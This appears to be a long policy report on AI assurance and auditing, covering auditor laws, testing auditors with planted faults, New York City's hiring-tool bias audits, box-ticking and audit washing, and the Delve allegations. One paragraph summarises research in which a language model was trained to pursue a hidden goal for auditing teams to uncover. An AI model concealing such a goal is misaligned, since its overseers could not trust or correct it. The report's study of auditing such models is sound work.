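The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the personnel software company Workday, opposed both bills. In a letter about SB 813 two weeks before the signing, BSA (2026) argued that California should first decide which uses of AI need an outside check and what the check should cover. It also pointed out that the bill didn't require an IVO to have a minimum level of experience, a record of similar audits, accreditation, or independent validation of its methods. The state's designation might still impress customers and courts.

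BSA represents the companies that these auditors would examine, and it would rather have those companies assess their own impacts. But it is right about the qualifications. The agency could include all four in its criteria, though the law doesn't require it to.

The argument about timing is less convincing. In 2025 the association had already opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, partly on the grounds that the field lacked a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct (BSA, 2025). AB 1405 is an attempt to provide one. If legislators had to wait until a framework existed before they could write one into law, firms would go on selling audits without it.

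Virginia has chosen to study the question first. HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and, if the commission recommends one, whether the state could license IVOs. The Transparency Coalition describes this as an order to recommend licensing, which overstates it. The commission had a budget of $25,000, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), and a deadline of 1 November 2026. The framework would aim to prevent personal injury and property damage, so it probably wouldn't help a job applicant whom a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects.

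### What an auditor needs to know

All these schemes need some idea of what a good auditor can do. ISO/IEC 42006 has a long list, and the Alan Turing Institute researched the question for the UK roadmap. Applied to the CV tool, the main skills are:

- **Statistics and machine learning**, to see that a ratio based on 182 successful applicants is uncertain, and to know where in the training data a bias might come from
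- **Auditing**, to choose which records to examine and to check that people follow a policy as well as having one
- **Law**, mainly on discrimination and data protection
- **Knowledge of the trade**, such as how companies recruit warehouse supervisors
- **Knowledge of organisations**, to work out who can move the cut-off and who would notice
- **Judgement about effects on people**, to trace a harm, such as the loss of good candidates from temping agencies, back to the decision that allowed it
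- **Dealing with people**, to get a recruiter to admit that nobody reads past the thirtieth name, and to stand by a finding that the client dislikes

Few people have all of these, and ISO/IEC 42006 lets a team share many of them. The Turing research found that people who audit governance need more of the soft skills, while technical testers need deeper knowledge of complex systems. Both need to understand the client's sector. Most firms train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and rarely practical.

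ISO/IEC 42006 gives social knowledge much more weight in its list of knowledge than in its entry requirements. Every auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year with AI systems. They also need 24 hours of audit training and some supervised experience. Neither a recruiter nor a sociologist who has spent ten years observing recruiters would qualify. Either could join the team as a technical expert, but only under an auditor's direction. A certifier can include socio-technical expertise on its team, but the standard makes it easier to hire another security specialist.

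### Competent auditors can be wrong

Nearly all the checks described so far are about whether an auditor is competent, meaning that it has suitable training, independence and procedures. A competent auditor can still be inaccurate, either by missing faults that exist or by reporting faults that don't.

This was already a concern in 2022, when Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*. They surveyed 152 people who audited algorithms or did closely related work, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Audits were poorly defined and had no widely used standards, so claims that a system had passed one were hard to verify. The researchers recommended formal evaluation of auditors and possibly accreditation. Auditors of AI management now have both, but neither measures how often the auditors are right.

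A competent auditor may also be using a bad tool. The World Privacy Forum reviewed 18 tools from governments and international organisations, such as official guides and toolkits, and found faulty measures in seven. Its figure of 38% is the share of these tools with faulty measures, not a share of auditors or audits. The Forum criticised, among other things, the use of the American four-fifths rule outside its original setting. The contract in Leeds uses the rule in this way, so an auditor who checks that contract perfectly will still be applying a doubtful test.

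Accreditation comes closest to testing accuracy when an assessor watches an audit. The assessor can see whether the auditor asks sensible questions and follows up on odd answers. But the assessor doesn't know what faults the client has either, so they may not notice if the auditor misses one.

AB 1405 contains the only direct mention of accuracy in the two Californian laws. It requires a registered auditor to describe the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. This should discourage exaggerated claims, but the requirement doesn't apply to a firm that makes no such claims.

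### How to test an auditor

The most direct test is to give a firm systems with known faults. Testing laboratories routinely take a similar test, in which they measure samples whose contents the organiser already knows. For AI, an organiser could prepare 20 versions of the CV tool, ten of them sound and ten with a planted fault, such as taking points off short CVs. A firm might detect eight of the ten faults but also report a fault in three of the sound versions.

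Now suppose that one in ten hiring tools on the market has a fault of this kind, and the firm audits 100 of them:

| | Faulty tools | Sound tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm reports a fault | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| Firm gives a clean report | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

After a clean audit report, a buyer can be 97% sure (63/65) that a tool is sound, up from 90% before the audit. The buyer can compare that gain with the audit's price. Most of the reported faults are false alarms, so someone needs to recheck them.

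The table also shows why scoring firms by their share of correct verdicts would mislead. This firm is right on 71 of the 100 tools, but a firm that does no work and passes everything would be right on 90. A fair test has to count missed faults and false alarms separately. It also needs many more than 20 versions, because a firm that finds eight faults out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

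AI researchers have run a test like this, although not on firms competing for customers. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which lacked that access, did not. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, but the exercise shows that testing auditors with planted faults is practical and that access affects the result.

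Firms may also try harder when they know somebody is testing them. To avoid this, the organiser could have an ordinary company submit the faulty system as a normal job. The warehouse company could do the same with altered CV scores when it chooses between bidders.

A second approach is to have two firms audit the same tools separately. Suppose each firm examines 100 tools and fails ten. They agree on 86, only slightly more than the 82 or so expected if each had failed ten at random. Both firms passed 83 of those 86, and only three tools failed both audits. The firms are therefore mostly finding different faults, or reporting faults that don't exist. Even close agreement wouldn't prove accuracy, since two firms with the same testing software can miss the same faults.

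A repeat test is useful only if it uses the same version of the system, the same scope and the same criteria, so the two tests of Changi Airport's chatbot in Singapore don't qualify. Testing every system twice would also double the cost, so a regulator would probably repeat only a sample of tests. In the United States, a public board already inspects a selection of the audits that accounting firms carry out on listed companies.

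Finally, one can track what happens to the systems a firm has passed. This is the most realistic measure, but the results are hard to interpret. A firm that audits hiring tools will see more complaints than one that audits tools that summarise meetings, even if its work is better. Many failures also never become known, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. And if a tool goes wrong a year after its audit, the auditor may have missed the fault, or the developer may have introduced it since the audit.

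The ten years of records that California requires could help to separate these cases. An investigator could use them to find the version that the auditor tested and run the same test again. Deployers hold the rest of the evidence in complaint records like the one in Leeds, which shows how many rejections a recruiter reversed and for whom. Comparing assurance firms would require collecting these records from many companies.

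Neither California's laws nor the British consortium's first-year tasks include any of these tests. The consortium could add one cheaply by sending the same faulty system to a dozen volunteer firms each year. It could publish the detection rates without naming the firms at first, since few would volunteer if a poor result might be made public under their name. Until someone does this, the AI lead can ask a bidder how many faults it found the last time someone tested it with planted faults, and how many it reported that weren't there.

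## What happened when New York City required bias audits?

California's new laws set rules for AI auditors but don't require any deployer to hire one. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have some hiring and promotion software independently audited for bias every year. It was the first law anywhere to require this of commercial systems. Few employers have published an audit, and nobody knows how many were required to.

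### What the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, and must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. The employer must do one of three things with the output:

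- rely on it alone
- give it more weight than any other criterion
- use it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors

If the warehouse company in Leeds opened a depot in Queens and told its recruiters there to open only the CVs that scored above the cut-off, the law would cover the CV tool. It wouldn't cover the same tool if company policy gave the score 30% of the weight, and experience and a recruiter's impression 35% each.

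An employer that uses a covered tool must have had it audited for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results by sex, by race and by both together. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice has to explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

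The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the developer. The developer has no duties under the law, largely because the city has little power over companies based elsewhere.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. *Int. No. 1894-A*, the bill's text on intro.nyc, sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations at the top rate would cost about $547,500.

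Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but 25% of Asian women score above the median. An employer that published those figures would have met its duty under the law, though it might still lose a discrimination case.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. A ratio of 1 means that the tool selects the group as often as any other. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

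| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio for men | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Pooled data | 70 of 200 | 65 of 200 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

At employer A, the tool selects women half as often as men. At employer B, it selects men two-thirds as often as women. Both ratios are well below four-fifths, but the disparities run in opposite directions, so the pooled figures look fine.

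Employer A can publish the 0.93 because the rules let an employer rely on an audit of other employers' data if it also gave the auditor its own data, or if it has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum for the employer's share of the data. Even an employer whose own three years of results are enough for a separate audit may choose the pooled audit. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data.

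Pooling is useful because an employer with 12 applicants from some group can't learn much from their selection rate. But the rules could have required employer A to publish its own 0.50 next to the pooled 0.93.

For tools that score people without selecting them, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can't reliably detect bias. For example, if 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, so they were criticising a measure their own employer would have to use.

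### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find. About four months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers in case the search had missed something.

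The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The true rate among the city's employers could well be lower, because the researchers included some employers they already knew had published an audit. On the other hand, the students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed any notices sent only to applicants.

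An audit may be missing for many reasons, so it doesn't follow that about 95% of employers broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the report where nobody would look, or read the results and kept them private. Some of these are breaches and others aren't, and an outsider can't tell which applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*.

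Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some may have been right. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

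At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding of only nine such ratios among 386. Those 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 each. If low ratios occurred at random at a rate of nine in 386, about half of the reports would contain at least one.

A low ratio also doesn't prove that a tool is biased. An audit can compare as many as 14 combinations of race and sex with the group that did best, and some small groups will do badly by chance.

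The ratios above 0.8 aren't very reassuring either, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Say a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 of 150 and the ratio 0.60. If it selected them, the women's rate would be 95 of 150, well above the men's. Gerchick and colleagues used this method to calculate that 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

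Readers could learn nothing about the tool from some of the data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will look fair to every group even if the tool treats real applicants unfairly.

Pooling data also caused problems in practice, because readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies that used tools from the developer HireVue contained identical results, probably because they drew on the same analysis. The rules may well allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue can't learn from such a report how the tool treats that company's applicants.

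### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most liked the aim of the law but thought it worked badly. Several complained that its scope was too open to interpretation. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that large employers and AI companies had lobbied to weaken the definition of a covered tool. In public comments, civil society groups had warned that the phrase "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the phrase, and the city kept it.

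Getting data was the main practical problem. The law binds the employer, but the developer often holds the data. One auditor described being "kind of aggressive" with a developer to get it, and others ran into confidentiality agreements between employers and developers. The auditor could largely choose which data to use, and said it would be easy to pick rows that gave "stellar results".

Some clients had no records of applicants' sex or race, and a few believed that this made bias impossible. Auditors sometimes guessed these from applicants' names, which the rules prohibit, according to Groves and colleagues. One client assumed that half of its applicants were women because half of the population is. If it assumed the same about the people it selected, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 1.00 for any tool.

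The interviewees didn't agree on what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some did the audit, some gave advice afterwards and some certified other people's audits. Several thought they could advise and audit the same client, while others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor, which the final rules clearly don't allow.

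Sixteen people is a small group, and many of them sell services that a stricter law would make more valuable. Some of the researchers had also taken part in the public debate over the rules. But the auditors' account of the data problems fits what Gerchick and colleagues later found in the reports.

### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the system "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

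The department waited for complaints, but many would never have reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75% went to the wrong place. The department also found only one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

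Those 17 were potential breaches, and nobody has shown how many were actual breaches. But both sets of reviewers had the same public documents, so the department can't attribute the difference to a lack of access.

The city accepted most of the state audit's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* tells employers to expect stronger enforcement. DCI sells bias audits, so it would benefit if employers believed this.

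The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, along with a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but most of the priorities it names are consumer matters such as hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. A fine for a missing or faulty audit would be better evidence that enforcement of the law has changed than a larger budget.

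### Five weaknesses and what to do about them

The definition is narrow because it depends on how much weight an employer gives to the score. This makes some sense, since a score that recruiters ignore does little harm, but the weight in a policy may differ from the weight in practice. Recruiters in Queens might have a policy that gives the score a 30% weight and still read only the first thirty names on the ranked list. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. That would include some harmless tools. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, raises a similar objection to other proposals in the city, arguing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that broad definitions in a package of new AI bills could cover routine software. A lighter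 audit for low-stakes tools would answer part of that objection.

Even with a better definition, employers would usually be the first to decide whether the law covers them. The problem is that they can do so without telling anyone. A law could require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement that names its hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, gives the reason. The 23 employers that told the researchers the law didn't apply to them had presumably reached that view already, so writing it down would take little work. A regulator could then check a sample of these statements and penalise employers for false ones. Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and they want a public website to hold all the audits.

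A single measure leaves too much out. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. A better law would require audits to report the employer's own results at its actual cut-off, with pooled results as a supplement, and a range that accounts for small numbers and missing data. These changes need no new science. They would make audits longer and harder for applicants to read, though few applicants can understand the current ones.

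The lack of a pass mark, combined with discrimination law, gives employers a reason to hide poor results. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while one that hides the audit risks a city fine that may never come. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below four-fifths, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Half of the published audits contain low ratios, though, so some employers do disclose poor results.

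Requiring employers to respond to a result below 0.8 would probably work better than making 0.8 a fixed minimum. A fixed minimum would be arbitrary, and auditors who can choose their data could help clients to reach it. Under a duty to respond, the employer would have to investigate, publish an explanation and either fix the tool or justify it. This is closer to how American employment law already treats the four-fifths rule. Lawmakers could also give some legal protection to employers that publish bad results promptly and act on them, but rejected applicants should still be able to sue.

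Enforcement relies on complaints from people who can't see the breach. An applicant who gets no notice doesn't know that software scored her, so she has no reason to look for an audit. She also can't use this law to complain that the tool is biased. The department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists three things that people can report: no audit, no published summary and no notice. Random inspections would fix much of this. A regulator could pick 100 employers a year, ask what software they use and read their audits properly. The Comptroller's staff read 32 companies' audits this way, and their results suggest that it is worth the time.

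These remedies depend on each other. Widening the definition achieves little unless someone checks compliance, and random inspections are of little use if most employers can truthfully say that the law doesn't cover them. If a city could make only one change, compulsory statements about hiring software would probably be best, because they would finally show how many audits there ought to be.

### What the law achieved

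Defenders of the law can argue that it created the first habit of disclosure and the first body of auditors. One interviewee called it "the first pancake", meaning a poor first attempt that makes later ones better.

Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors by late 2024. Some did more than the law required. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an audit for New York City's law that also examines how the employer governs its tools and assesses their risks. Other firms built software to do the calculations. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe one such product, made by their firm, Eticas. Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that the law had got clients to document their systems and talk about how they use them.

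The public reports are fairly strong evidence that a market exists. Whether disclosure became a habit is less certain, because Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. Claims that clients now think differently come from people who sell services to those clients, and nobody has compared the clients with similar companies elsewhere.

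It is unknown whether hiring became fairer. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City. That reduces bias from software, but the recruiters who took over may be more or less biased than the software. A researcher could compare different groups' interview rates before and after July 2023 at companies with offices in both New York City and New Jersey, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the data needed.

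One clear benefit of compulsory publication was that it let outsiders discover that an auditor had tested a hiring tool with random numbers, and that several employers had posted the same results. Most private AI audits never face such scrutiny, and there is no particular reason to think they are better than these.

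## When does assurance become box-ticking, and what prevents it?

Assurance becomes box-ticking when people complete the steps of a check without learning whether the system works or whom it harms. The New York audit that used random numbers had a method, a table of ratios and a published summary, so its paperwork looked like that of any other bias audit. Box-ticking rarely requires fraud, because an auditor can honour the contract, complete the form and issue an accurate report that is still no use to its reader.

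Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described this pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997), after Britain had begun extending audits from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors can't observe most of this work directly, so they check an organisation's own controls, and organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can check. He described two ways this can fail, *decoupling*, where an office prepares documents for the auditor and so keeps the audit away from the real work, and *colonisation*, where the audit changes the real work, often for the worse.

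Suppose the recruiters in Leeds must fill in a form whenever they overrule a score. It is decoupling if the AI lead completes all the forms herself on the last day of the month, and colonisation if recruiters stop overruling scores because they hate the form. Power's book interprets British institutions and measures very little, so it is more useful for understanding how audits become box-ticking than for estimating how often this happens.

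*Audit washing* means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system or organisation look more trustworthy than the evidence allows. Unlike with box-ticking, the auditor may have done nothing wrong. For example, a careful audit of one feature becomes audit washing when the sales department presents it as an audit of the whole product. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied the idea to AI in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. They argue that audits without clear standards can give false assurance even about illegal practices.

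Bogen and colleagues warn in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Their example is New York City's narrow law on hiring tools.

### Five causes

The client usually chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose the developer of a CV-scoring tool asks three firms, before hiring one, how they would treat wrong scores for CVs with two columns. Two would count them as faults, and the third would call them a formatting issue. If the developer hires the third, it has chosen part of the audit's result without anyone lying.

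Money isn't the only thing that can influence evaluators. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about frontier AI companies, more than 100 signatories say that evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. An evaluator who meets all these conditions may still want to be invited back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this point about AEF-1, the Forum's own independence standard, and argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. These gaps don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding, but a standard for independence ought to cover a conflict as obvious as a pending job offer.

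The client also tends to set the audit's scope. The CV tool's developer may sell it for six kinds of job and know from its own tests that it works best for office staff. If the developer commissioned an audit of only the office version, the findings would be accurate and favourable, but they would not show how well the tool works for warehouse jobs.

Documents are easier to check than effects. An auditor might have 40 hours to complete a 60-item checklist. If 55 items require checking a document and each takes half an hour, 12.5 hours remain for the other five. One of those five is to find out whether good candidates from temping agencies are disadvantaged, which could take weeks on its own. Checking documents also causes fewer arguments, because two auditors will nearly always agree on whether a policy exists.

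A certificate can bring the same benefit whatever its quality. For example, many customers' purchasing forms have a box for a security report, and a careless report fills it as well as a careful one. The problem can be worse when the benefit is legal, because developers would have a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier if a certificate protected them from lawsuits.

Finally, often nobody checks the assurance provider's work. Accreditation and registers provide some oversight, but mostly of a firm's competence and conduct. Readers can't tell a report that wrongly finds no problems from an accurate one until somebody repeats the work.

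### When leniency pays

A simple model shows how these causes interact. Suppose an assurance firm finds a serious fault in a client's tool. If it reports the fault, it has a 50% chance of losing £300,000 of future business from that client, an expected cost of £150,000. If it issues a clean report instead and somebody finds out, it loses £1 million in damages and business from other clients.

Suppose an honest report costs an assurer £150,000, and being caught giving an undeserved clean report costs it £1 million. At a 5% chance of detection, the clean report has an expected cost of £50,000, so leniency is £100,000 cheaper than honesty. At 20%, the expected cost is £200,000, and honesty is £50,000 cheaper. The two cost the same at 15%. These numbers are invented, but they help to compare remedies, because each remedy changes a different part of the calculation.

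| Change to the model | Expected cost of honesty | Loss if caught | Honesty is cheaper once the chance of detection passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £150,000 | £1 million | 15% |
| The client must soon change firms, so only £100,000 of business is at stake | £50,000 | £1 million | 5% |
| Courts award more, which doubles the loss | £150,000 | £2 million | 7.5% |
| The firm is small and has only £200,000 to lose | £150,000 | £200,000 | 75% |
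| Somebody else chooses the firm | £0 | £1 million | 0% |

The small firm's result is worrying because most specialist AI assurance firms are small. The threat of £1 million in damages does little to deter a company that would go bankrupt at £200,000.

The model makes auditors look more calculating than most of them are. Many would report the fault and accept the loss. The pressure probably affects borderline decisions, such as whether a fault is "serious", whether to test another 200 CVs, or whether the developer's explanation is good enough. An honest auditor can decide all of these in the client's favour without intending to mislead anyone.

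### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, where plants that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

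They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system, while 233 had a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements (*back-checks*).
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

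Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. If the 7% were all real violations, 52 of every 93 plants with a clean report were over the limit, so a clean report provided almost no information about a plant's emissions.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the system mattered more than the auditors' characters.

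The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The effect is modest, but it came mostly from the dirtiest plants, where a cut does the most good. Few studies of auditing measure whether the harm itself fell.

The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one had the largest effect. With random assignment but no back-checks, auditors might have been independent but put little effort into their audits.

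The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI, because an assurance firm that depends on the developer for its next contract is in much the same position as the auditors under the old system. Back-checks also suit AI fairly well, since a developer can keep an exact copy of old software, whereas a factory can't preserve the smoke from its chimney.

Most AI assurance lacks other conditions that were present in Gujarat. Particulates have a unit of measurement and a legal limit, while two competent people can disagree about how to measure fairness in hiring. The audits in Gujarat were compulsory, and the regulator could close a plant. A developer that dislikes its randomly assigned auditor can usually cancel a voluntary audit. Random assignment also needs plenty of auditors who can do the same job. There may be enough for hiring tools, but hardly for frontier models.

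### HireVue's audit

HireVue, an American company, sells video interviews and software that scores them. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about it to the Federal Trade Commission, partly because the software analysed applicants' faces. HireVue later hired ORCAA, an audit firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis and that, according to the audit, its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

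Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, read the audit report and objected in *Fast Company* that month. ORCAA had examined only a set of ready-made assessments for people starting their careers, not the facial analysis that had drawn most of the criticism. Readers also had to accept restrictions on how they used the report before downloading it.

Engler showed that HireVue claimed more in its announcement than the audit supported, but not that ORCAA was wrong about the assessments it examined or that HireVue's other assessments were biased. HireVue also commissioned the audit when no law required one, and most of its competitors had no audit to show.

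The case is still a fair example of audit washing. An applicant or employer who read only the announcement would have thought the audit covered far more than it did, and the terms of access made that impression harder to correct. A sentence in the announcement naming the assessments ORCAA had examined would have prevented most of this misunderstanding.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, information security certificates and similar documents. These don't cover how well an AI system does its job. But several of Delve's customers are AI start-ups, and deployers often see a SOC 2 report when they buy an AI tool.

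On 18 March 2026 a former client of Delve, using the pseudonym DeepDelver, published *Delve* (2026), a long accusation that the company "fakes compliance". Delve answered two days later in *Response to Misleading Claims*, and its chief executive, Kaushik, followed with *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*.

| Subject | Allegation | Delve's first reply | What Delve later said it had changed |
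|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The platform supplied minutes of board meetings and records of tests that never happened | These are templates, which customers must review and finalise | The platform now says clearly that templates are only starting points |
| Conclusions | Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review | Licensed auditors test the controls, and only they issue final reports | It has stopped any automation that interacts with audits |
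| Auditors | More than 99% of clients in six months went to two firms, which approved reports without real checks | Customers can choose their own auditor or an accredited, independent one from Delve's network | It has removed firms that didn't meet its standards and offered free re-audits |
| Similar reports | Reports for different clients were identical | Shared standards and auditors' templates make overlap normal | Nothing specific |

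Kaushik apologised, writing that Delve had grown fast and "fell short" of its own standard, but he denied the main accusations. He blamed a cyberattack by someone who bought Delve's service under false pretences. That may explain how the documents got out, but it is irrelevant to whether they are accurate.

The allegations against Delve were still unresolved in the spring. *The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's report for the business magazine *Inc.*, and The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describe allegations and denials, but neither reports a finding by a court or regulator. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which isn't a finding either. The closest thing to a finding came from a client, Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software. Its internal audit found gaps between its policies and its practice,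 but such gaps are common and don't prove that anyone faked a report.

Delve says in its own account that customers receive a draft report to edit and that the auditors test the controls "next". This order can be innocent, because in a SOC 2 examination the company itself writes the description of its system. But it would be damning if the draft already contained test results.

The accuser's account of the sale is also revealing about buyers. Delve allegedly cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. At $100 an hour, that test alone would cost $20,000. The accuser's company signed anyway, and adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. If this is true, the company wanted the report more than the security, and a stricter auditor would have lost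 the sale.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be legally liable. The accounting profession has noticed a wider problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA has told accountants who review other firms' work to look for risks that come with high volumes of SOC 2 examinations. The AI lead in Leeds can partly protect herself by asking the accounting firm named on a report what it tested, which the firm should be able to explain.

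### What the remedies would cost

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) is the closest proposal to the Gujarat experiment. Garcia and Siegel Singh want a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to audits. This would stop developers from picking a lenient firm. They prefer private auditors under government oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, in their view, made federal agencies less independent. But the clearinghouse would also be open to political pressure, and its control over assignments would give people a reason to pressure it.

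The fees would be opt-in, which is the proposal's main weakness. A developer that expects a bad audit has a strong reason not to opt in, unless large customers refuse to buy from developers that don't. A public body would also take time to build and have to spread its costs over enough audits to be affordable.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund with separate management, which would also reduce the antitrust problems that arise when competitors pool money. Assessors would need a record in red-teaming and good internal security. These requirements are sensible for testing a general-purpose model, but they would exclude an ethnographer who knows how recruiters read a ranked list.

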